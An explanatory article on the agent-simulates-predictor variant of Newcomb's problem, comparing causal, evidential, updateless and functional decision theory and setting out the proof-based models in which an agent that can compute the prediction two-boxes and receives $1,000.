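# The agent-simulates-predictor problem: Newcomb's problem when the chooser can compute the prediction

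## The problem: Newcomb's boxes when the chooser can work out the prediction

The agent-simulates-predictor problem is a variant of Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in decision theory about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. In the usual version, the chooser does not know the prediction. In the variant, which Gary Drescher proposed in April 2010, the chooser has more computing power than the predictor and can work out the prediction before acting. Drescher argued that this extra power costs the chooser $999,000, although one would expect it to help or at worst make no difference.

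### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces two boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The large box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing, and the agent cannot see which. The agent can take only the large box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). Earlier, a predictor forecast the choice. It put the million in the large box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent's actions now cannot change the contents.

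| | Large box full | Large box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Robert Nozick first discussed the problem in print in 1969, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate since then without a consensus. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the large box contains. But if the predictor is nearly always right, one-boxers nearly always find the large box full and leave with $1,000,000, while two-boxers nearly always find it empty and leave with $1,000. One-boxers can come out ahead on average even with a much less accurate predictor. If it is right with probability R about both kinds of chooser, one-boxers average R × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − R) × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so one-boxers average more whenever R exceeds 0.5005.

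Some writers attribute the conflict to how the problem is stated. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb’s paradox teach us?*, argue that the two recommendations presuppose different Bayes nets, or diagrams of how the choice and the prediction are related. Neal answers that one of their two readings makes the prediction statistically independent of the choice, and so leaves out the predictor's skill, which is essential to Newcomb's problem.

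Neal also lists the conditions for a proper Newcomb's problem. The agent may know everything about the set-up, including something about the predictor's method, but it does not know the actual prediction. Nothing else the agent knows should change its probability that the prediction is correct, given that it one-boxes or given that it two-boxes. Drescher's variant breaks both conditions.

### Four theories of choice

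Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act whose causal effects are best in expectation. To compare two acts, the agent imagines changing the act and whatever the act would cause, and holds everything else fixed, including the contents of the large box. If p is the agent's probability that the large box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so the agent two-boxes whatever p is. A competent predictor can foresee this and leaves the large box empty. Many causal decision theorists accept that the agent gets only $1,000, and reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people.

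Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. It works out the probability of each outcome conditional on each act, whether or not the act would cause the outcome. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of $990,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so the agent one-boxes. The standard objection to EDT involves correlations that don't come from prediction. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking is harmless. An EDT agent may refuse to smoke because smoking would be bad news, even though refusing wouldn't lower its risk of cancer.

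*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai 2009) introduced updateless decision theory (UDT). It treats the agent as a program that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. The agent considers what would logically follow from each possible output, including how any process in the world that contains the program, or something logically equivalent to it, would run. It does not first rule out the possibilities that its observations have excluded. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) separates two ideas in UDT. The first is to choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each possible observation, without using information gained later, and then to follow it. The second is to judge each policy by supposing that the agent's algorithm selects it everywhere the algorithm runs. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the prediction varies with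 the algorithm's output, so a UDT agent one-boxes.

Functional decision theory (FDT) is closely related to UDT. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) hold that an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision function wherever anyone computes that function or reasons about it. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but it makes no sense to imagine one giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because a good prediction depends on its decision function in this way. It smokes in the lesion case because the lesion does not depend on that function. In the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer, the agent compares whole policies, as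 it does under UDT.

### The agent simulates the predictor

In Drescher's variant, the payoffs and the rule for filling the large box stay the same. The predictor relies on a high-level understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power, rather than a detailed simulation of the agent. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full, so it can work out the prediction. This doesn't cause an infinite regress, because the simulated predictor uses only general reasoning about UDT agents, and the agent never has to run a copy of itself.

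The agent starts by deducing the prediction. From then on it no longer regards the prediction as something that hangs on its own computation. Let F be the statement that the large box is full, and suppose the agent has deduced F, so that P(F) = 1. Then for any act A to which the agent gives a probability above zero,

P(F | A) = P(F and A) / P(A) = P(A) / P(A) = 1.

If the agent has deduced that the box is full, the probability that it is full stays at 1 whether the agent supposes that it one-boxes or two-boxes. If the agent has deduced that the box is empty, that probability stays at 0 under either supposition.

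Knowing the prediction removes the agent's whole case for one-boxing. In the ordinary problem, with a 99% predictor, the large box was full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. That difference of 0.98 was worth $980,000, far more than the $1,000 in the small box. Once the agent knows the prediction, the difference is zero, so it two-boxes for the extra $1,000 whether the large box is full or empty. It gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if the box is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty.

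The predictor knows that the agent follows UDT and will simulate the predictor, so it can go through the reasoning of the last two paragraphs. It does not need to know in advance which prediction the agent will find, since the agent two-boxes either way. It concludes that the agent will two-box and leaves the large box empty. The agent simulates the predictor, correctly deduces that it predicted two-boxing, and takes both boxes as predicted, getting $1,000.

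An agent with a different decision theory would have done better, provided that it one-boxed here and the predictor could tell that it would. An agent that one-boxed after the predictor had concluded it would two-box would get nothing.

By Neal's conditions, this is no longer Newcomb's problem. The ordinary problem requires the agent's probability that the prediction is correct to be the same given either act. Here the agent knows the prediction, so that probability is 1 given one act and 0 given the other. This leaves open what the agent ought to do, and why greater computing power should make it poorer. The argument so far is also informal, and it assumes that a weaker predictor can reach a firm conclusion about a stronger agent. A model in which both parties search for mathematical proofs makes that step exact.

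### The version with transparent boxes

Decision theorists had already considered agents who know the prediction. Drescher's book *Good and Real* (2006) contains a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent, so the agent can see what is in the large box. The predictor simulates what the agent would do if it saw $1,000,000 in the large box, and puts the money there if and only if the simulated agent one-boxes. This rule gives a definite result for every agent. For example, an agent that would two-box on seeing the large box full and one-box on seeing it empty will find it empty and one-box. This does not contradict the prediction, which was only about what the agent would do if it saw the box full.

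If the agent sees that the box is full, CDT and EDT agents both two-box, since they know the contents and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers this the rational choice, though he grants that almost all one-boxers end up with a million and most two-boxers leave with $1,000. An FDT agent still one-boxes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, it considers what would happen if its decision function returned "two-box" on seeing a full box, and concludes that it would very probably be looking at an empty one. If the predictor is 99% accurate and the agent two-boxes whenever it sees an empty box, one-boxing on a full box has an expected value of $990,010, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

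They support this with Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem in which a driver rescues a traveller stranded in the desert only if the driver predicts that the traveller will pay $1,000 once in town. Many people feel that the traveller ought to pay, even though the traveller is already in town by then, just as the agent already sees the full box. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two problems as equivalent. Whether or not this intuition is right, the example shows that UDT and FDT give an answer for an agent who *sees* the prediction. A policy specifies a choice for each thing the agent might see, and the agent can evaluate the choice for "full box" without first assuming that the box is full.

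In Drescher's 2010 problem, the agent sees nothing that distinguishes a full box from an empty one. It calculates the contents from its initial knowledge of how the predictor works. The predictor's task is also different. With transparent boxes, the predictor has to determine what the agent would do in a hypothetical situation, and the answer does not depend on what it then puts in the box. In the 2010 problem, it has to predict what the agent will actually do after computing that prediction.

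Drescher questioned the distinction between looking and calculating in a discussion of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's earlier theory and a forerunner of FDT. Suppose someone gives a conjecture to an automatic theorem prover, which reports that the conjecture is true. One could say that the user learned this by mathematical reasoning, which the machine carried out, or by observing a physical object, the machine's output. If the two are not distinct, a theory that treats seeing a full box differently from proving that it is full needs a justification for doing so.

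### Where the problem came from

Drescher says he distilled his problem about boxes from cases of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a similar difficulty, which Wei Dai and others had already discussed. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Drescher's problem first circulated on a small mailing list for decision theory. In 2011 Vladimir Slepnev published it, with Drescher's permission, on the discussion site LessWrong, together with a formal model.

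Slepnev also described a similar game, which Soares and Fallenstein retell. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote; otherwise both receive nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human, who has only heard that UDT agents are excellent predictors, reasons that the agent will foresee any number and adjust to it, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, its best reply. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent, and compare the human's position to a first-mover advantage.

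Work continued on LessWrong and on the research forum of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky, Soares and Fallenstein worked. In 2015 contributors there examined what happens when agent and predictor reason from mathematical axioms of different strength. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page collects posts ranging from Slepnev's to several from around 2017 and 2018. Their topics include whether the problem is a fair test of a decision theory and whether an agent can escape it by settling on a policy early.

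### Why the result is puzzling

Drescher's agent follows UDT, and it two-boxes. This is odd because people usually cite UDT and FDT as theories that favour one-boxing, even when the agent already knows what is in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT agents never expect to lose by gaining information and don't need to bind themselves in advance, because they act as they would have bound themselves to act. Simulating the predictor seems to be just another way of gaining information, and before the predictor made its forecast, the agent would gladly have committed itself to one-boxing.

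Part of the trouble is that an updateless agent, though it doesn't update on its observations, still has to work out what would follow from each of its possible outputs. Dai left that job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a component that forms beliefs about logical facts, and said that how it should work was an open problem. With enough computing power, this component will calculate the prediction while the agent is still comparing its options. Because the agent has calculated the prediction rather than observed it, its policy of not updating on observations doesn't apply.

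FDT has a corresponding gap. An FDT agent needs a graph of which facts would vary with the output of its decision function. If the prediction varies with that output in the graph, the agent one-boxes, however sure it is about the contents of the large box. If the prediction is fixed in the graph, like any other result of arithmetic, the agent two-boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares take the graph as given, and describe how to derive it as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. The answer was clear in the calculator example because both machines compute the same sum. It is less clear for Drescher's predictor, which runs a short argument about agents of that type and never computes the agent's decision function.

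Another participant in the discussion remarked that such a predictor might as well be a rock, since its forecast does not depend on the agent's decision. Drescher agreed that there was no dependence in the sense that UDT then defined, but denied that this settled what the agent should do. It was still an open question whether that sense of dependence is the right one for making decisions, and UDT's use of it is not a sufficient reason to think so.

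## How an agent that reasons by proof ends up with $1,000

In Drescher's argument, the agent deduces the prediction and the predictor deduces the choice, but Drescher did not specify what either of them can deduce. In 2015 the mathematician Patrick LaVictoire wrote down two versions of Newcomb's problem using proof-based UDT, a form of updateless decision theory in which deducing something means finding a formal proof of it from fixed axioms. The two versions have the same payoffs and differ only in which axioms each party uses and how far each can search for proofs. The agent gets $1,000,000 in one version, but in the other it simulates the predictor and gets $1,000.

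### Choosing an act by searching for proofs

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a decision problem as a pair of computer programs. The agent program returns a number A, which is 1 for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing. The world program runs the agent program and returns a payoff U in dollars. Neither program involves chance, and the agent can read the source code of both.

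For Newcomb's problem, the world program starts by putting $1,000 in the small box. It then runs the agent program to predict the agent's choice, and puts $1,000,000 in the large box unless the result is 2, meaning the agent takes both boxes. Finally, it runs the agent program again to get the actual choice and pays out the contents of whatever the agent takes.

The agent looks for proofs of statements of the form "if A = a, then U = u". When it has searched up to some maximum length of proof, it takes the act with the highest payoff it has found. Two such statements have short proofs here:

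- if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000;
- if A = 2, then U = 1,000.

Both proofs follow the lines of the world program without using the agent program's code. The agent therefore one-boxes, as UDT is supposed to do in the ordinary problem.

Later versions fix the order of the search. In *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*, Slepnev has the agent start with the best conceivable outcome and work down. LaVictoire's agent does the same in four passes. It looks for a proof that either act yields $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the first act for which it finds such a proof, and two-boxes if it finds none.

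### Proofs about acts not taken

These statements use the "if ... then" of formal logic, which is weaker than the everyday one because "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. If the agent two-boxes, "A = 1" is false, so "if A = 1, then U = 42" is true, and it would be true with any other number in place of 42. Vladimir Nesov, another contributor to this work on LessWrong, points out in *Controlling Constant Programs* that one of the two statements is always true merely because its "if" part is false. The other is about the act the agent takes, so it determines the real payoff.

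The agent can choose the worse act if it finds one of the empty statements before it has decided. Suppose that act 1 pays $5 and act 2 pays $10. The agent finds a proof that act 1 pays $5 and a proof of "if A = 2, then U = 0", so it chooses act 1. Since it doesn't choose act 2, "A = 2" is false, which makes the statement about act 2 true. The proof of that statement contained no error, but it cost the agent $5. Writers on the subject call such proofs spurious.

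Slepnev and Nesov proposed several ways to keep them out. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011), the agent first checks whether its axioms prove that it will not take some act, and if they do, it takes that act at once. The post calls this playing chicken with the universe. If the axioms proved "A ≠ 2", the agent would return 2, making the theorem false. Sound axioms, from which only true statements follow, therefore never prove that the agent will avoid an act. They also never prove two different payoffs for one act, because that would imply that the agent does not take it.

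*A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) gets a similar effect by using the lengths of proofs. The agent stops once it has found a payoff for every act, and notes the length L of the longest proof it needed. It then searches up to a much greater length, such as 10 to the power L, for a proof that it will not take some act. If it finds one, it takes that act. In the example with $5 and $10, if the agent found the spurious proof that act 2 pays nothing, the longer search would also find the natural proof that act 2 pays $10. Together these would prove "A ≠ 2", and the agent would then take act 2, making the statement false. Sound axioms can't prove a false statement, so the agent never finds the spurious proof.

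Searching from the highest payoff down also gives some protection. If the agent found a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000, it would one-box. The statement would then be about the act it took, so the payoff would actually have to be $1,001,000. Since one-boxing never yields more than $1,000,000, there is no such proof. LaVictoire's proofs use this step several times.

None of these rules makes every search for proofs safe. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that takes advice from a separate program. The program looks only for a proof of the statement that act 1 pays $5 and anything else pays at most $5. If it finds one, the agent takes act 1 and gets $5, which makes the statement true. One can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that proves this about a statement also proves the statement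 itself. So the program finds its proof, and the agent takes $5 when it could have had $10. An ordinary search would accept the natural proof about act 2 if it found that first, but this program ignores it. According to the post, however, a search could go wrong in the same way by accident, for instance if it began with the acts that seemed likely to have short proofs.

### Two systems of axioms

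LaVictoire's versions of the problem use two standard systems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a set of axioms for the whole numbers, with addition, multiplication and proof by induction. One can encode computer programs as numbers, so PA can also express statements about what programs do. If a program stops, PA proves what it returns, because a proof can follow the run step by step. ZFC is the usual set of axioms for set theory, and it is enough to formalise nearly all ordinary mathematics.

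ZFC proves everything that PA proves, and it also proves that PA is sound. In ZFC one can construct the whole numbers as a set, check that PA's axioms are true of them, and check that each rule of inference leads from true statements to true statements. PA cannot prove its own soundness. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if PA is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, it cannot even prove that it is consistent.

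A party's axioms determine which proofs exist for it to find, and its computing power determines how long a proof it can find. LaVictoire gives one party stronger axioms and the other more computing power. The first searches for proofs in ZFC up to a length limit N, while the second searches all proofs in PA, however long.

A search through infinitely many proofs would never end if the proof it was looking for didn't exist. LaVictoire therefore describes this party as having a halting oracle, an imaginary device that instantly determines whether a given program ever stops. If the program searches for a certain proof and stops when it finds one, the oracle can determine whether that proof exists. LaVictoire also mentions a finite version, in which both searches are limited but one limit is much higher than the other.

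### The lemma

Both results rest on one lemma. Take a program that returns either 1 or 2, and suppose that ZFC has a short proof that the program stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof of this statement:

the program returns 1 if and only if PA proves that it returns 1.

One half of this follows from soundness. ZFC proves that whatever PA proves is true, so if PA proves that the program returns 1, it returns 1. For the other half, if the program returns 1, it does so after finitely many steps, so a complete record of the run exists, and PA can prove the result from that record. The same reasoning applies if the program returns 2.

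The record may be enormous. A commenter on LaVictoire's post pointed out that it is longer than he had estimated, because each line has to include the contents of the machine's memory. The lemma still holds, because ZFC only has to prove that PA has such a record, not reproduce it, and a general argument about programs that stop does this in a few lines. These proofs are "short" in the sense that their length grows roughly with the logarithm of N, so for a large N they fall well inside the limit.

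### The agent trusts the predictor

In the version that ends well, the agent has stronger axioms and the predictor has more computing power. The predictor goes through the proofs in PA until it finds one that the agent one-boxes or one that the agent two-boxes. It fills the large box if it finds the first kind, and leaves it empty if it finds the second kind or neither. The agent makes its four passes through the ZFC proofs of length up to N.

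The agent's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the agent program. ZFC proves that the agent one-boxes if and only if PA proves that it does. The predictor fills the large box exactly when it finds such a proof, so ZFC also proves, within the limit:

if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000.

The agent reaches this statement on its second pass unless something stops it earlier. A proof that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 would stop it. But the agent would then two-box, the predictor would find a proof of that in PA and leave the box empty, and the payoff would be $1,000. ZFC could also prove the actual payoff by carrying out the computation, so it would be inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, then, no such proof exists, and for the same reason there is no proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 or that two-boxing yields $1,000,000. The agent therefore one-boxes, PA proves that it does, and the predictor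 fills the box.

The agent never calculates what is in the box. To do that, it would have to follow the predictor's search as far as the record of the agent's own complete run, which is far too long for the agent to reach. It knows only how the contents depend on its action. LaVictoire calls this arrangement agent-trusts-predictor.

### The agent simulates the predictor

Now the agent and the predictor swap methods. The predictor searches the ZFC proofs of length up to N for a proof of what the agent will do, and leaves the large box empty if it finds none. The agent makes its four passes through all the proofs in PA, so it now has more computing power than the predictor but weaker axioms.

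As before, let F be the statement that the large box is full. The following argument can be carried out in ZFC:

1. The predictor's search is limited, so the lemma applies to the predictor's program. If F is true, PA proves F. If F is false, PA proves that F is false.
2. Suppose that F is true. PA proves F, and therefore proves "if A = 2, then U = 1,001,000". The agent is looking for exactly this on its first pass. It cannot come across a proof that one-boxing yields $1,001,000 beforehand, since it would act on that proof and get only $1,000,000, and PA is sound. So it two-boxes.
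3. Suppose that F is false. PA proves that the box is empty, and therefore proves "if A = 1, then U = 0" and "if A = 2, then U = 1,000". On its first two passes the agent finds nothing. A proof that promised $1,000,000 or more would lead it to an act that pays $1,000 at most, which PA's soundness again rules out. On the third pass it finds that two-boxing yields $1,000, so it two-boxes.
4. F is either true or false. So the agent two-boxes.

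This argument is short enough for the predictor to find, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. The agent works out that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

The result depends on steps 2 and 3. In the version where the agent gets $1,000,000, it could prove that the box was full *if and only if* it one-boxed, and it had no separate knowledge of the contents. Here PA proves what the box contains, so the agent derives the same contents whether it supposes A = 1 or A = 2. This is the formal counterpart of Drescher's remark that a probability of 1 stays at 1 whatever the agent supposes about its act.

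| | Agent trusts predictor | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Agent searches | ZFC proofs up to a limit | all PA proofs |
| Predictor searches | all PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to a limit |
| Agent can prove | the large box is full if and only if it one-boxes | the large box is empty |
| Agent's choice | one box | both boxes |
| Payoff | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

The argument also explains how a predictor with little computing power can foresee what the agent will do. The predictor considers both possible contents of the box, and in each case uses the soundness of PA to rule out the proofs that might have led the agent to a different choice. It never has to follow the agent's search. The agent cannot use this argument about itself, because PA does not prove its own soundness. So in this model, the predictor is weaker than the agent only in computing power. But extra axioms don't guarantee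 foresight. *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* describes a predictor that has PA and a long series of further correct axioms, but still cannot foresee every choice of a proof-based agent.

### Slepnev's model of 2011

LaVictoire's losing case closely resembles the model Slepnev had published with Drescher's problem four years earlier. LaVictoire had overlooked this model and added a credit after Slepnev pointed out the similarity.

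In Slepnev's model, the agent and the predictor both have limits on proof length, and the agent's limit is much higher. The predictor has the agent's axioms plus one stating that those axioms are consistent. In the comments on *A model of UDT without proof limits*, Slepnev explains that this extra axiom gives the predictor short proofs of some statements for which the agent has only long proofs or none. For example, the agent cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent.

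The predictor reasons as follows. The agent has enough time to simulate the predictor, so it will find out that the large box holds some amount X. It will then prove that one-boxing yields X and that two-boxing yields X + $1,000. Suppose it one-boxes anyway. Then it must also have found a proof that one-boxing yields at least X + $1,000. One-boxing can't yield both amounts, so the agent's axioms imply that it does not one-box. They also imply that it does, because they are strong enough to trace its run. The agent's axioms are therefore inconsistent, which contradicts the predictor's extra axiom that they are consistent. The predictor concludes that the agent will two-box.

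Here too the predictor doesn't need to know X. The main difference is that Slepnev adds a single axiom about consistency, while LaVictoire uses all of ZFC and the soundness of PA. LaVictoire's contribution is mostly the comparison with the version in which the same kind of agent one-boxes. The comparison shows that the agent two-boxes because it can determine the prediction without reference to its own act, not simply because it reasons by proof.

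### Oracles in place of length limits

The limit N complicates these arguments because it is an arbitrary number in a program, the results hold only if it is large enough, and every step needs a check that the proof is short. LaVictoire wrote up another version without the limit, based on an idea of the researcher Jessica Taylor.

The party with the greater computing power now uses PA together with every true statement of the form "every whole number has property P", where a computer can check P for any particular number. One example is "No number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA". No computer could list all the true statements of this form, but a halting oracle could recognise them by telling whether a search for a counterexample ever stops. The party with the stronger axioms has a halting oracle for ZFC, so it learns at once whether ZFC proves a given statement, however long the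 proof. The other party needs a still more powerful oracle, which does the same for the extended PA.

A close analogue of the lemma covers any statement built with "and", "or" and "not" from statements of the form just described. ZFC proves that such a statement is true if and only if the extended PA proves it. A true statement about all numbers is one of the added axioms, and a false one has a counterexample that PA can check. In the other direction, ZFC proves that the extended PA is sound, since all the added axioms are true by definition. As before, an agent that uses ZFC one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, while an agent that uses the extended PA two-boxes and gets $1,000.

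The oracle version removes the length limits, the bounds on running time and the condition that N be large. Neither the agent nor the predictor can miss a proof by running out of time, so the loss in the original version cannot be due to where the limits were set. The two oracles still differ in strength, and ZFC can still prove the other system sound.

LaVictoire states this version for modal UDT, which describes the agent by formulas of provability logic, the logic of what a formal system can prove about provability. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) had used that logic to design programs that read each other's source code and then play a single round of the game. These programs can cooperate with partners whose code differs from their own, and never cooperate with a partner that defects. According to Slepnev, the modal approach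 is equivalent to using PA directly, with the advantage that an algorithm can always work out what such an agent will do.

### What the losing agent cannot prove

A comment under LaVictoire's first post pointed out that the axioms of the agent that ends up with $1,000 do not prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. This is also true in Slepnev's model, and one could argue that it makes two-boxing right. Newcomb's problem assumes that the agent has good reason to trust the predictor. The agent that reasons in ZFC has such a reason, because ZFC proves that the predictor's system is sound. The agent that reasons in PA does not, because it cannot rule out that ZFC is inconsistent and the predictor's forecast worthless.

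It is hard to give the agent the missing axiom. In the discussion of Slepnev's model, one participant called the predictor's knowledge of the agent's consistency an unfair advantage, but noted that if each party had an axiom stating that the other was consistent, both would be inconsistent. The agent could then reason that if its own axioms were inconsistent, the predictor could prove it, which would contradict the predictor's axiom that they are consistent and make the predictor inconsistent. Since the agent has an axiom that the predictor is consistent, it could conclude that its own axioms are consistent too. By Gödel's theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent.

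The version with oracles also counts against ignorance of consistency as the full explanation. "No number encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC" is a statement about all numbers of the required form, so if it is true, it is one of the agent's axioms. This agent therefore knows that the predictor's axioms are consistent, and it still two-boxes. It lacks a proof that ZFC is right about its own choice. An agent of this design cannot have such a proof from sound axioms if it can also work out the forecast. If the agent could prove "if the predictor proves that I two-box, then I two-box", it would prove that it two-boxes, because it can also establish that the predictor has found such a proof. It would then follow vacuously that one-boxing yields $1,001,000. The agent would find this on its first pass and one-box, so its axioms would have proved something false.

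One proposed solution is for the agent to regard the predictor's axioms as *probably* consistent, but it came without a proof that the agent would one-box. The agent might treat its own two-boxing as evidence that the axioms were inconsistent, which could make two-boxing look better than it is.

The other observation is that PA proves that one-boxing yields $0 but never proves that it yields $1,000,000. Both statements are vacuously true, because the agent does not one-box. If PA proved both, this would be a familiar case of spurious proof, and if it proved neither, the agent would simply lack an answer. The comment called it worrisome that PA proves only the one that discourages one-boxing.

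The rule of playing chicken with the universe does not help here, because it blocks proofs that start from "the agent will not one-box", and this proof starts from the contents of the box. UDT was meant to ask what would follow if the agent's program returned something else everywhere the program matters, including in the predictor's search. If the program one-boxed for reasons provable within the limit, the predictor would have filled the box. The statements that PA proves leave this out. A defender of two-boxing can still accept the proof, because the box is empty and taking it alone would bring nothing. In the discussion under *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, one participant already put Drescher's problem among the "unfair" ones, for which the proof-based approach had no good account. Proposed repairs either change the point at which the agent settles the prediction, as in Nesov's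 proposal for a diagonal step before the simulation, or replace proofs with the gradually improving probabilities of a logical inductor.

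## Whether a weaker predictor can be right about a stronger agent

Drescher's problem assumes that the predictor correctly predicts the choice of an agent with more computing power. Some readers have objected that this is incoherent. An agent that can simulate the predictor can find out what it predicted and do the opposite, so it seems the predictor could be right only by luck.

In an early discussion, one commenter objected that the problem treats the predictor as both right and wrong, because it foresees two-boxing, yet the agent assumes that the prediction would be the same if it one-boxed. But one-boxing is only a supposition the agent makes to compare its options. The agent actually two-boxes, so the prediction is correct. The argument about doing the opposite is a more serious objection.

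### Doing the opposite of the prediction

To diagonalise is to compute a prediction of one's own act and then do the opposite. Let P be any predictor that reads an agent's program and answers "one box" or "two boxes" within some time limit. One can always build an agent that P gets wrong:

1. Write an agent program D that contains a copy of P and can produce its own source code. Programmers have standard ways of making a program do this.
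2. Have D run P on the source code of D. P answers within its time limit, so D needs only slightly more time than P.
3. If P answers "one box", D two-boxes. If P answers "two boxes", D one-boxes.
4. P's answer about D is therefore wrong.

So no predictor is right about every agent that can simulate it. Wolpert and Benford mention a more general theorem that every prediction algorithm fails on at least one prediction task.

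Alan Turing's proof that the halting problem is unsolvable uses the same construction. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program eventually stops. One could then write a program that runs H on its own source code, loops forever if H predicts that it will stop, and stops if H predicts that it will loop forever. H would be wrong about this program, so no such H can exist.

Both arguments are about methods that have to work for *every* program, so they don't make any particular program unpredictable. For example, it is easy to prove that a program stops if all it does is print one word. Even D is a problem only for P and for predictors with no more time than P, because a predictor with more time can run D to the end and see what it does. The argument shows that each predictor gets some agent wrong, but it doesn't produce one agent that they all get wrong. Drescher's predictor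 only has to be right about the agent that faces the boxes, and that agent need not be D.

### The contrary chooser

Philosophers debated a similar argument in the 1960s. Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described a "contrapredictive" chooser, who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else at stake. The chooser knows all the information the predictor uses and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implies that the chooser will do a certain thing, the chooser works this out and does something else. So the information implies either a false prediction or none at all.

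Keeping the prediction secret doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can reconstruct it. The chooser doesn't have to be human either. Scriven remarks that programming a computer with this motive would be simple, and Ismael holds in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that a device designed to act against any prediction revealed to it is physically possible.

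David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), replied that Scriven had overlooked a premise. If the predictor fails only because it ran out of time, its failure doesn't show that the choice was unpredictable in principle. Scriven's argument therefore needs the predictor to have time to finish its calculation and the chooser to have time to copy it. But the time each needs depends on how much calculating the other does. The argument works only if some pair of time limits lets both finish, which Lewis and Richardson call the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to believe it. If only the predictor finishes, the chooser never learns the prediction and the predictor succeeds. If the predictor doesn't finish, it can only guess.

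They also consider a chooser with no time limit that waits until it has either copied the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. Such a chooser would be unpredictable. But if a chooser can be unlimited, so can a predictor. If both are unlimited, either both finish, which is the disputed premise, or both calculate forever. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

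They do grant Scriven that for any possible predictor there is some possible chooser it cannot predict. Scriven wanted a stronger claim, although his own comparison with Gödel's theorem fits this weaker one quite well. Gödel showed that systems of a certain kind always leave some formula unproved, however much one strengthens them, but he did not find a single formula that no system can prove. Scriven says that, in the same way, more knowledge about a person makes new predictions possible but always leaves others impossible.

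Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, reject the explanation based on calculating speed. They require the predictor to write down its answer at a definite time, early enough for the chooser to react, so the answer will be wrong however fast the predictor is. Newcomb's problem meets this requirement, since the predictor fills or empties the large box before the agent chooses. Drescher's agent also has more computing power than the predictor, so Lewis and Richardson's reply would not help the predictor either, and the agent could prove it wrong if it wanted that above all.

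### What the agent gains by diagonalising

Scriven's argument requires a chooser who wants to surprise the predictor, but the agent wants money. He calls a chooser contrapredictive if they value surprising the predictor more than the most they could lose by switching from one option to another, and he accepts that the theorem doesn't apply to anyone else.

An agent in front of the boxes doesn't meet this condition. If it calculates that the predictor expects one-boxing, it gains $1,000 by taking both boxes, but if the predictor expects two-boxing, it would lose $1,000 by taking only the large box, which is empty. The agent therefore two-boxes in both cases, so a prediction of two-boxing is correct.

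Rummens and Cuypers put the general situation as an equation, P = f(P), where P is the prediction and f is the rule that turns a prediction into an act. A correct prediction is a solution of this equation. When there are only two options, there are four possible rules:

| Agent's rule once it knows the prediction | Correct predictions | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| One-box whatever the prediction | "one box" | $1,000,000 if the prediction is correct |
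| Two-box whatever the prediction | "two boxes" | $1,000 if the prediction is correct |
| Do what the predictor expects | both | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite | none | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Rummens and Cuypers discuss the last two rules and regard solvable cases as exceptional. With two options, though, three of the four rules have a solution. A correct prediction is impossible only if the agent always does the opposite of what was predicted.

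Diagonalising is also a poor rule to follow here. It pays $1,001,000 only if the predictor expects one-boxing. Suppose the predictor is careful, and fills the large box only when it has established that the agent will one-box. It cannot establish this about a diagonalising agent, since the agent would find out and two-box, so it leaves the box empty. The agent simulates the predictor and finds that the box is empty. It treats this as a prediction of two-boxing, so it does the opposite, takes only the empty box, and gets nothing. It would have had $1,000 if it had taken both boxes.

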